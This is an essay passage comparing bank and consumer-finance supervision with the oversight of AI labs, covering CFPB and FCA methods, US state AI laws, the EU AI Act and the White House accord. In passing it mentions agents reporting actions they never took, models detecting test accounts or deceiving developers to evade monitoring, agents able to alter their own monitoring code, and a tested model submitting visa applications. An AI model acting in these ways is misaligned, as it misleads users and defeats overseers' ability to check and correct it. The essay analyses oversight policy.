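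About 60 days before a full CFPB examination, the examiners discuss what they want to see with the firm's managers, and then request records from a set period. These might include training materials, sales scripts, recorded calls, complaint files and minutes of the meetings that approved a product. Examiners also ask about pay schemes, because a bonus for every sale can undermine a careful script. They then interview staff and test individual transactions. They pick files from different branches and sales channels, and add more if the first batch is too small to support a conclusion. An examination used to take about eight weeks.

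Files contain only what the firm recorded. If an adviser tells a customer in person that an investment cannot lose money, the file may contain only a signed risk warning. Supervisors can check what staff say to customers through mystery shopping, in which people pose as customers and report what they were told. Mystery shopping with human shoppers is slow and expensive, so supervisors usually use it to supplement the files.

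To judge what they find, CFPB examiners apply three legal tests:

- A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.
- It is deceptive if it misleads, or is likely to mislead, people who interpret it reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices.
- It is abusive if it materially interferes with their understanding of a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of their ignorance of the risks, their inability to protect their own interests or their reasonable reliance on the firm.

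When a firm aims its marketing at a group such as young people, examiners judge deception from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. Accurate small print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, goes further. It requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support retail customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Customers should get products that meet their needs and offer fair value, communications they understand, and help when they need it. Firms must also monitor whether customers get these things. This makes firms do much of the searching for harm, which is sensible because they have all the files. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes the FCA's findings, published in July, on how firms do this monitoring.

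The FCA often compares firms through horizontal reviews, which it calls thematic or multi-firm reviews. One review of 23 payments firms rated just over half of them satisfactory, according to *Is your house in order?*, a blog post by the consultancy Shapes First. Forvis Mazars' *Consumer Duty* reports that in another review, of 20 insurance firms, the FCA criticised some for relying on measures such as the share of product reviews finished on time. Such figures measure staff activity rather than what happened to customers. An AI lab could make the same mistake by reporting how many safety tests it completed before a launch.

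If the FCA wants an independent view of a firm, it can order a skilled-person review. An outside expert investigates and the firm pays, but unlike in an ordinary external audit, the FCA sets the scope. The FCA used this power 31 times in 2025/26, and the 19 reviews that finished that year cost an average of £2.5 million. The firm appointed the expert in 26 of the 31 cases, and an expert who hopes for more work from such firms has a reason to be lenient.

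A CFPB examination ends with a meeting, a report and a rating on the same five-point scale as CAMELS. The rating reflects how well the firm's system prevents harm, so a firm can score badly even if examiners find no violations. It can also score well despite some violations if it found them itself and fixed them promptly, and if few people were harmed. This gives firms a reason to look for their own faults. For each violation, examiners weigh the root cause, how severe the harm was, how long it lasted and how many people it reached. They are most concerned when managers knew of a violation and let it continue. The CFPB (2026) now focuses its "matters requiring attention" on patterns of lawbreaking with identifiable harm and on clear breaches of disclosure rules. Most of its supervisory work never reaches the enforcement division.

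The FCA can ask a firm to accept a binding restriction, such as taking no new customers until it has fixed a problem, and can impose the restriction if the firm refuses. It also identifies the senior manager responsible for that part of the business and may ask that manager to commit personally, in writing, to getting the problem fixed.

A British customer seeking redress complains to the firm first and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. When many customers have been harmed in the same way, the FCA can require a redress scheme for all of them, including those who would never have complained.

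### The same steps at an AI lab

At a lab, each file examiners review would be a chatbot conversation or a record of everything an agent did to carry out one task. Examiners could use complaints, cancelled subscriptions, reports by doctors and teachers, and the lab's business model to choose which labs and products to examine. A companion app that earns more the longer people talk to it deserves attention for the same reason as a lender that depends on late fees for its income.

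Examiners could check whether a product misled its users by comparing the lab's advertising with the error rates in its own tests. If the lab promotes a chatbot for health questions and knows that it gets one drug-dosage question in twenty wrong, a line at the bottom of the screen about possible mistakes may not be enough to avoid misleading users. Examiners can test agents more exactly, because the record contains both what the agent did and what it reported to the user. They can look, for example, for runs in which the agent reported a booking it never made.

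Examiners could check a lab's promises about data by taking a sample of conversations that users had deleted or excluded from training and looking for them in the lab's storage and training sets. To check whether known faults had been fixed, they would take the lab's dated list of problems and search conversations from after each recorded fix for the same behaviour.

Examiners would need a different legal test from the American one to judge how a chatbot treats people in distress. Under the CFPB's standard, substantial injury usually means lost money, and emotional harm ordinarily counts only in cases such as harassment by debt collectors. But some of the worst harms from a chatbot would be to someone's health or state of mind. The Consumer Duty's concept of foreseeable harm is easier to adapt, because a lab can foresee that some of its users will be suicidal, and examiners can check whether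 it prepared for them.

Mystery shopping should work better at a lab than at a bank. Software can open thousands of test accounts and hold long conversations while posing as a particular kind of user. It can also repeat each conversation, which matters because a model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. The lab would have to keep every version of the model it had offered during the review period, or examiners would be testing a product that no complainant had used. Examiners would also have to read real conversations, in case the model detected the test accounts.

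A supervisor short of technical staff could borrow the skilled-person review. A frontier lab could easily afford the fee. It would be harder to find experts who understand the models and neither work for a lab nor hope to, so the supervisor should appoint the reviewer itself.

### A worked example: users who may be minors

Suppose a lab's terms promise that users under 18 will get a restricted version of its chatbot that refuses sexual role-play and refers them to human help if they mention self-harm. Software estimates each user's age from how they write and what they ask. Parents complain that the restrictions do not work, and a supervisor opens an examination covering January to June. The figures that follow are invented.

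The supervisor's request asks for:

- the rules for the restricted version and every change to them;
- tests of the age-estimation software, with minutes of the meeting that decided how sure it must be before it restricts an account;
- complaints from parents, schools and users, and the lab's replies;
- the list of known faults, with dates;
- the targets and bonuses of the team that runs the chatbot.

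The minutes matter because the lab had to choose between two errors. Restricting accounts on slight evidence will treat many adults as children and may make them upload identity documents to regain full access, while waiting for strong evidence will leave more children with the adult version.

Examiners then draw 400 conversations, with names removed. They take many from accounts where a parent complained or the user mentioned school, so the results will not give a failure rate for the whole service. Two reviewers read each conversation and judge that 120 probably involve a minor. The lab had restricted the accounts in 90 of those conversations and missed the other 30.

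| | Conversations | Replies broke the rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, account restricted | 90 | 9 |
| Minor, account not restricted | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 21 |

The lab has two faults, and fixing only one would not be enough. With perfect age estimates, the 30 missed users would move to the restricted version, but its replies break the rules about one time in ten, so about 12 failures would remain. A flawless restricted version would also leave 12, all among users the lab mistook for adults. The lab had wrongly restricted 35 of the 280 conversations that seemed to involve adults, so the examiners had to consider the effect on adults before recommending that it restrict more accounts.

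The examiners next use software to write as a 14-year-old on 50 restricted test accounts. The restrictions hold on 49 of them over the first 20 messages but on only 38 after 200 messages. This points to a fault in long conversations, and the examiners find it in the lab's own list of known faults. An engineer had reported it in February. In March managers postponed the repair because it reduced the time people spent on the app, and the team's bonuses depended on that time.

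The finding is much more serious because the lab knew of the problem, as it would be at a bank. The supervisor gives the lab two weeks to repair the fault and a month to change the bonus scheme. Until its age estimates improve, the lab must apply the self-harm rules for minors to any account whose user's age is uncertain. This restricts adults only slightly, and the lab must offer them a way to prove their age without keeping their documents. A named senior manager has to confirm the changes in writing. If the lab refuses, the supervisor could stop it from opening new accounts. Examiners later repeat the test conversations and read a new set of real ones, because a repair might work only on the cases they already showed the lab.

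Redress starts with finding the people affected. The lab would use software to search every conversation since February, and reviewers would check a selection of the results. It could refund subscriptions and, if it had promised not to train on minors' conversations, remove them from its training data. Telling the families is harder, because a letter to the parents might expose a child who had asked the chatbot about abuse at home. The lab might therefore have to contact the user first and offer help from a person. An ombudsman or a court would have to look at each case of serious injury.

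Compensation, the last step, carries over least well from finance. A firm that sold someone the wrong pension can at least estimate the loss and pay it, but a refund can't restore a teenager's health, and the record of a conversation rarely proves that the conversation caused what happened afterwards. Conduct supervision of a lab would therefore have to rely more on stopping harm early, and less on compensation, than conduct supervision of a bank does.

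### Where the translation strains

Conduct rules in finance mostly protect the people who use a product, but a lab's products can hurt people who have never used them. A chatbot might falsely accuse a real person of a crime, or a scammer might use a model to write convincing messages to thousands of pensioners. The victims may not know which model was involved.

Bank regulators have faced part of this problem before. The CFPB's manual describes a case that the OCC brought against a bank whose telemarketer customers had deposited large numbers of cheques drawn on other people's accounts, many without permission. The OCC alleged that the bank lacked adequate policies to prevent or detect this, although basic checks would have cost far less than the victims lost. A supervisor could similarly ask a lab how it looks for users who run scams and how quickly it closes their accounts. The supervisor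 should also accept complaints from anyone, though this would still miss victims who never discover that AI played a part.

Privacy is a more awkward problem, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank, and many would object to an official reading them. Examiners could read conversations on the lab's premises with names removed, though a long conversation can identify someone without a name. They could also have software search the conversations and pass only a small number to human readers. The law firm Linklaters notes that the FCA has named a similar tool as good practice, one that scans recorded calls for signs that a customer is vulnerable. But that tool is for firms checking their own calls, which is less intrusive than a government search. The law should therefore limit examiners to the subject of the examination and bar them from passing what they read to the police,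 except perhaps where someone's life is in danger. Some conversations will no longer exist because the lab promised to delete them. Using test accounts would be a better way to deal with this than forcing labs to keep everything.

There is also no settled standard for a good answer. Reasonable people disagree about how a chatbot should respond to a 16-year-old who asks about contraception, or to an adult who wants a frank discussion of suicide. Financial firms have had the same problem with their own AI systems and asked the FCA for standardised benchmarks, according to MLex's *Standardized AI benchmarks are needed ahead of testing* (2025). A supervisor could start before people agree on every answer, by focusing on the promises that labs have published and on replies that almost nobody would defend, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. Horizontal reviews could then show which labs do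 much worse than the others. But comparing labs would not reveal a fault they all share, so legislators would still have to settle some of the contested questions.

### When the lab did not deploy the model

Many people use a lab's model through another company's product. Suppose that product is a homework app. The app's owner knows each user's school year, writes the model's instructions and may hold the only copy of the conversations. The lab can retrain the model and may know of faults that the app's owner doesn't. If a child comes to harm, each company can plausibly blame the other.

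Financial supervisors usually begin with the firm that faces the customer. CFPB examiners judge what a contractor does for a bank as though the bank had done it, and the CFPB's compliance review procedures (2017) include a module on oversight of service providers. In its review of how firms monitor outcomes, the FCA calls on them to consider whether customers are faring badly elsewhere in the distribution chain and to get information from other companies where necessary, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty*. The FCA can also put pressure on the company higher up the chain. Linklaters describes a firm that had failed to oversee the representatives who acted under its authorisation. After the FCA intervened, the firm agreed to end its relationship with them and appoint no new ones.

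For AI, the company that deploys a model in an app should be responsible for how the app treats its users, since it chose the audience and the instructions. But a small company cannot thoroughly test a frontier model or repair it, and if a fault appears in fifty apps, examining each app separately would be a slow way to find it. The lab should therefore be responsible for faults in the model itself, for warning deployers about them, and for cutting off deployers that ignore its rules. A supervisor would need access to both companies to work out which caused a failure. This division of responsibility does not work when a lab releases a model's weights for anyone to download, because the lab can no longer see who uses the model or withdraw it.

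### AI Live Testing as a precedent

The FCA already looks at AI systems while real customers use them. In AI Live Testing, which it proposed in April 2025, financial firms work with FCA staff and a technical contractor, Advai, as they put an AI system into service. The FCA chose eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and they began testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Their systems include agents that make payments and tools that explain credit scores to consumers.

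*Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes two phases in the FCA's work with a firm on an AI system. In the first, FCA staff learn how the system works, what data it uses and how the firm monitors it. In the second, they discuss with the firm how to test it and what evidence would show that customers get good outcomes. The FCA does not run the tests, approve the system or audit it.

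AI Live Testing is therefore a precedent for access to live systems, but only a weak one for examination. Firms apply to join, so the programme will probably attract those with less to hide. Finadium's *Firms think UK FCA’s AI Live Testing could help overcome “PoC paralysis”* reports that some firms wanted it kept separate from ordinary supervision. Their reason was presumably that they would speak less freely to someone who might later issue a finding. Most participants are also companies that deploy AI in finance. The FCA will not publish its evaluation until early 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the programme prevents harm.

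An AI agent can carry out a task in so many ways that no firm can test them all before release, and a human overseer cannot reliably check everything it might do. Examiners who looked only at a lab's tests before launch would therefore miss failures that appear in use. They would have to examine the live product again, with a new selection of the agent's runs, after each substantial change to the model or the tools it can use.

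The FCA has no general authority over AI labs and has said that it will rely on its existing rules for AI in finance. However, Scottish Legal News reports in *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* that the FCA is considering whether general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under regulatory oversight as people use them for financial decisions. Even if it goes ahead, a financial regulator would have much less reason to read a chatbot's advice to a frightened teenager than its pension recommendations.

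## What oversight are AI labs under now, and which model does it resemble?

No public authority routinely examines AI labs the way the Federal Reserve examines banks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the European Union has its AI Act, and the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Most of these target large-scale dangers, such as a lab losing control of a model, so their aims resemble those of prudential supervision. But they depend mainly on reports the labs write about themselves. The EU is the main exception, because its officials can demand access to a model and order changes to it.

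Five questions help compare the arrangements: what harm does each one target, what can the overseer see, how often does the overseer look, what can the overseer order, and who pays?

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the American law that most resembles financial supervision. It creates an office, called DIGIT, within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

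Many descriptions of the Act are out of date. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the earlier text with one that contains no such ban. Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

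The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that harmed a thousand teenagers in separate incidents. The Act therefore covers some of what a prudential supervisor would examine at a lab, but almost nothing that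 a conduct supervisor would examine.

DIGIT will learn about labs mostly from documents. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule, the developer must also send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The Act entitles DIGIT to the summary but not to the full assessment. The Act also lets labs redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Labs must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the Act gives DIGIT no express right to read them.

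Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If it threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a lab's most dangerous model, the lab might have no duty to tell DIGIT until someone was hurt. The only near miss that clearly counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. DIGIT could fill some of these gaps, because the Act lets it write rules that require further reporting.

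Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a lab from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without one. This resembles a bank's licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Act sets no safety conditions for filing and lists no grounds on which DIGIT could refuse. A company that failed to file would owe its unpaid fees and $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

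The state attorney general can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include misleading statements about catastrophic risk and a lab's failure to follow its own framework. Penalizing that failure gives published promises some legal force, but a lab with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments it could violate.

DIGIT is part of a financial supervisor, and its funding follows the financial model. Large developers share the cost of running the regime, much as banks pay for their own supervisors. Its staffing is far behind, though. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), whereas the New York Fed had an average of 21 people for each of its largest firms in 2014. More staff would help DIGIT to read reports critically,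 but the Act doesn't give them the main powers of supervision, such as inspecting a lab, interviewing its employees, testing a model or ordering a change.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the oldest of the three state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The two states differ in who receives the reports and how quickly. In California, labs report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and also send it summaries of their internal-use assessments. The state charges them no fee for this, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

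California also protects whistleblowers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own lawsuits. This protection matters more in a system without examiners, because if a lab's summary leaves out an awkward test result, an employee may be the only person who can tell the state.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the three laws to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on the auditor's access to the lab and on publishing the results. Developers pay for the audit and also pay fees towards running the regime, which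 Cooley (2026) compares with New York's.

The annual Illinois audit is narrower than an examination, because the auditor checks only whether the lab has complied with the law's framework requirements. Suppose a lab's framework promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it internally. An auditor could discover that the lab had skipped the test for two models. But if the framework had promised only a weak test, the lab could run it, pass the audit and still have a dangerous model. A prudential supervisor would ask whether the test was good enough, and could demand a better one. The auditor can do neither, and works for a company that may want a favourable report.

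According to DLA Piper (2026), all three state laws focus on transparency and reporting and place few direct restrictions on developing or deploying models. The firm considers the effect of the Illinois audits still unknown. Federal rules could replace some of this state oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency must list any federal requirements on incident reports, risk reduction or audits that are at least as strict as Illinois's, and labs that comply with these could then satisfy the state's own requirements. A voluntary federal pledge would probably not qualify, because it imposes no requirement.

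States will also receive separate reports about the same few companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could help officials spot a problem common to several labs, as a macroprudential supervisor would, but only if the labs had reported it.

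### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to supervision as defined here, because it gives officials both access and discretion. It applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. It also covers broader risks than the state laws do, including serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of deaths in one incident.

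Companies that provide these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office's powers escalate in steps, much as a bank supervisor's do. It can first demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether the company is complying, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can request access to the model through its API or by other means, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. The Commission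 can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A company that refuses access or ignores a required measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a lab with $30 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. But as with banks, the intermediate steps probably matter more than the maximum penalty.

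Even so, the Act does not establish routine examinations. The AI Office evaluates a model when it has a reason to, such as inadequate documents or an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It has no duty to visit each lab every year, and no team stays with one lab to learn how it works. The AI Office will therefore often need others to report problems. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints, which could help reveal faults that appear in many apps at once.

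The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. It is much less certain to cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research. That is a serious gap if the most capable models spend months inside a lab before release.

### Pre-release testing in the United States

The US federal government has no comparable powers over labs. In June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises its aims as helping government and business defend their systems, protecting American technology from theft, and developing advanced AI-enabled capabilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing time in their release plans for up to 30 days of government access to a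 model. Skadden also sees some continuity with the voluntary commitments on testing that the Biden White House obtained from the leading developers in 2023.

The order relies on voluntary cooperation, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). Early access resembles a bank supervisor's power to look at new products, but if officials found a serious danger, they could only try to persuade the lab to delay release. Tests before release also don't show how the lab's staff use the model internally or how it behaves once customers have it.

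### The White House accord and banks' lines of defence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that the two-page document sets out:

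1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
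4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Large banks organise their risk control similarly, in "three lines of defence". The first line is the staff who make loans or trades and apply the controls in their daily work. The second is the risk managers and compliance officers who set limits and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. The accord's first layer corresponds to a bank's first line, but its second layer combines parts of the bank's second and third. A lab's internal team that both advises on a safeguard and checks it would be reviewing its own advice.

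Banks also have external auditors and board committees, but a public supervisor tests whether each line works. Under the accord, reports go to the board committee, and no public official has to see them or any other part of the process. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also reads its terms as an invitation to self-policing.

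The accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

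These dates make it easier to see whether the companies are doing anything, but they mostly concern appointments and plans. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies write the minimum standards themselves and have to hire auditors a month before those standards are due, so an auditor who started promptly might have no agreed standard to use. At a bank, external rules and supervisory expectations would already exist.

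The task force is the nearest thing to a federal supervisor of AI labs. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has commissioned the President's science advisers to write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". One of its vice chairs will build a system through which labs can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

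The task force's first action shows why such a system could be useful. It followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". A bank supervisor might send a similar message, but could follow it with an examination and a deadline. The incident apparently injured nobody, so it would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the RAISE Act unless the model had deceived Anthropic in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

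### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs also pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access. An evaluator embedded in a lab with that access could read internal messages, talk to engineers and see how staff use a model long before its release. This would be closer to a resident inspector's work at a nuclear plant than anything in the state laws. It could also correct a weakness of the Illinois audits, because an evaluator who understood the lab could ask whether its tests were good as well as whether it had run them.

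But the lab can usually decide what an embedded evaluator may publish and whether the arrangement continues, and the evaluator cannot order anyone to fix a fault. The federal timetable does little to hold labs to the pledge, because none of its five commitments concerns access. A company could hire an auditor by 31 December, show the auditor only documents chosen by its own staff, and still meet the deadline. Announcing an appointment is therefore weak evidence that a lab has provided employee-level access. Better evidence would be a published agreement listing the systems the evaluator can use, and a report from the evaluator describing any requests the lab refused.

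### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Harm it targets | What the overseer can see | How often | What the overseer can order | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Usually every three months, and within 72 hours of an incident | More reporting, but no changes to a model | Labs, through fees |
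| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Much the same as in New York | Usually every three months, and within 15 days of an incident | No changes to a model | The state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Incident reports and audit results | Yearly audits from 2028, plus incident reports | No changes to a model; the attorney general can sue | Labs, through fees and audit costs |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, including wide effects on health, safety and rights | Documents and, where justified, the model itself | On request, with no fixed cycle | Repairs, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | The EU |
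| US order of June 2026 | Mainly threats to national security and cybersecurity | A model, if the lab agrees | For up to 30 days before release | Nothing | The government, for its own testing |
| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that use systems in unintended ways | Auditors see what the lab shows them; officials have no right to see anything | No fixed cycle | Officials can order nothing; the board can order changes | Labs |

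All six lean towards prudential supervision in the harm they target. Only the EU also gives public officials the power to order changes, though they can carry out an evaluation only if they have grounds for concern. The American arrangements are better described as disclosure, private audit and voluntary testing.

The difference would matter for an ordinary weakness that had not yet caused an accident. In the earlier example, a lab's internal agents can alter the code that monitors them. DIGIT might learn of this within three months if the lab had noticed the danger and mentioned it in a summary. DIGIT could not order the lab to remove the permission, though the attorney general could sue if the lab had broken its own framework. Federal testers would examine a model before release and might never see what it was allowed to do inside the lab. Under the accord, the internal team or the external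 auditor ought to find the fault, but if the board committee accepted the risk, no official could overrule the committee. The AI Office could demand a repair if the Act covered the model, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

Several other parts of prudential supervision are missing. None of the six arrangements requires officials to carry out horizontal reviews, rate how well each lab controls its models or approve a plan for closing a lab safely. Officials will therefore find it hard to tell whether one lab's safeguards are much weaker than another's, even when both have filed every report on time.

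Labs are under almost no conduct supervision. In the earlier example, where a chatbot's protections for minors failed after 200 messages, the lab would have no incident to report under the RAISE Act, and an auditor checking its catastrophic-risk framework would have no reason to read the conversations. The AI Office might take an interest if the fault spread widely enough to count as a systemic risk. Otherwise the family would have to rely on general consumer law, a private lawsuit or a state attorney general willing to sue after the harm. None of the six arrangements has officials read a sample of conversations or makes a lab look for other users harmed in the same way.

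## Does examining firms more often reduce harm?

Examining small banks more often probably reduces their bad lending. Most of the evidence on larger banks and on the treatment of customers concerns how many supervisors there were or how long they worked, which is not quite the same as how often they visited. Nobody has tested this at AI labs, because no public authority routinely examines them.

Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that the frequency of examinations more than doubles in the run-up to a failure. Frequent examinations therefore go with bad results even if they reduce harm, and simply comparing banks that are examined often with banks that aren't would give the wrong answer. Researchers have instead looked for cases in which similar firms received different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated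 to their condition.

### Visits, staff and hours at banks

The cleanest test of examination frequency alone is in Rezende and Wu (2013), *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*. US law requires supervisors to examine a bank at least every 12 months, but lets them wait 18 months if the bank is healthy and its assets are below a set limit. Between 1994 and 2012, the limit was first $250 million and later $500 million. Healthy banks just above and just below the limit should be very similar, except that examiners visit those above it more often. The gap between visits was about 98 days longer below the limit. Because the limit changed, Rezende and Wu could also subtract any other effects of being that size.

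The data covered more than 7,500 banks. Examining a bank 100 days sooner cut its non-performing loans, mostly those on which borrowers had fallen behind, by 0.64 percentage points of total lending. This is a very large effect, since the average was only about 1%. Write-offs also fell, by about a fifth, so faster write-offs don't explain the drop in bad loans. Profits rose, but that gain had disappeared three years later, while about two-thirds of the reduction in bad loans remained.

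The effect of three months is surprisingly large. The estimate was smaller, at 0.42 points, among national banks, which have only one supervisor, and larger among banks very close to the limits. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, Emmons (2012) objected that an earlier draft studied community banks and offered no general evidence about large American ones. Rezende and Wu accept that their results may not apply far from the limits, but the results bear directly on the US agencies' decision in September 2026 to let more small banks wait 18 months between examinations.

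An office move in the 1980s had a much larger effect on supervision. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, were lenders that mostly made home loans. In September 1983, the body that supervised them in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Examinations fell by 28%, and most of those that went ahead lasted only part of a day. Supervision took about two years to recover.

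*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the district's federally chartered thrifts, which numbered about 170, with those elsewhere under the same rules. By the end of 1985, the share of assets in risky property lending had risen about 7 percentage points more in the affected district. Its thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting methods that made their capital look stronger while its quality got worse. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, so the local economy was probably not the cause. In early 1986, other districts promised 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the increase in risk stopped.

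Kandrac and Schlusche estimate the damage at about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund roughly $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than their other findings because they inferred it from how risky assets led to failures in other districts. Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of these loans, so there was unusual scope for trouble. That makes the case more relevant to AI labs, which are also moving into activities their managers have little experience with.

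Both studies concern fairly small lenders. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) looked at larger banks and measured supervisors' hours instead of their visits. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts under a 1913 law, and each district's staff concentrate on its biggest banks. In 2014 the biggest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the biggest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A medium-sized bank can therefore get much more attention in one district than in another.

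The top banks in each district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. Their share of non-performing loans was 15% to 25% lower than at similar banks elsewhere, and their earnings were steadier. Their growth and profits were not noticeably lower. But the leading bank in a region may have loyal customers or weak competitors, which would also make it safer. Hirtle and colleagues tried to account for this but concede they cannot rule it out. The comparison also excludes the very largest banks, because they have no close match in another district.

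### Complaints about investment advisers

The best evidence on conduct supervision comes from American investment advisers, who recommend investments and have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. In 2012 most firms managing between $25 million and $100 million moved from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators, but their legal duties stayed the same. Congress made the change to free the SEC for other work, such as overseeing hedge funds, and reused a size limit from 1996, so the quality of the firms had little influence on the change.

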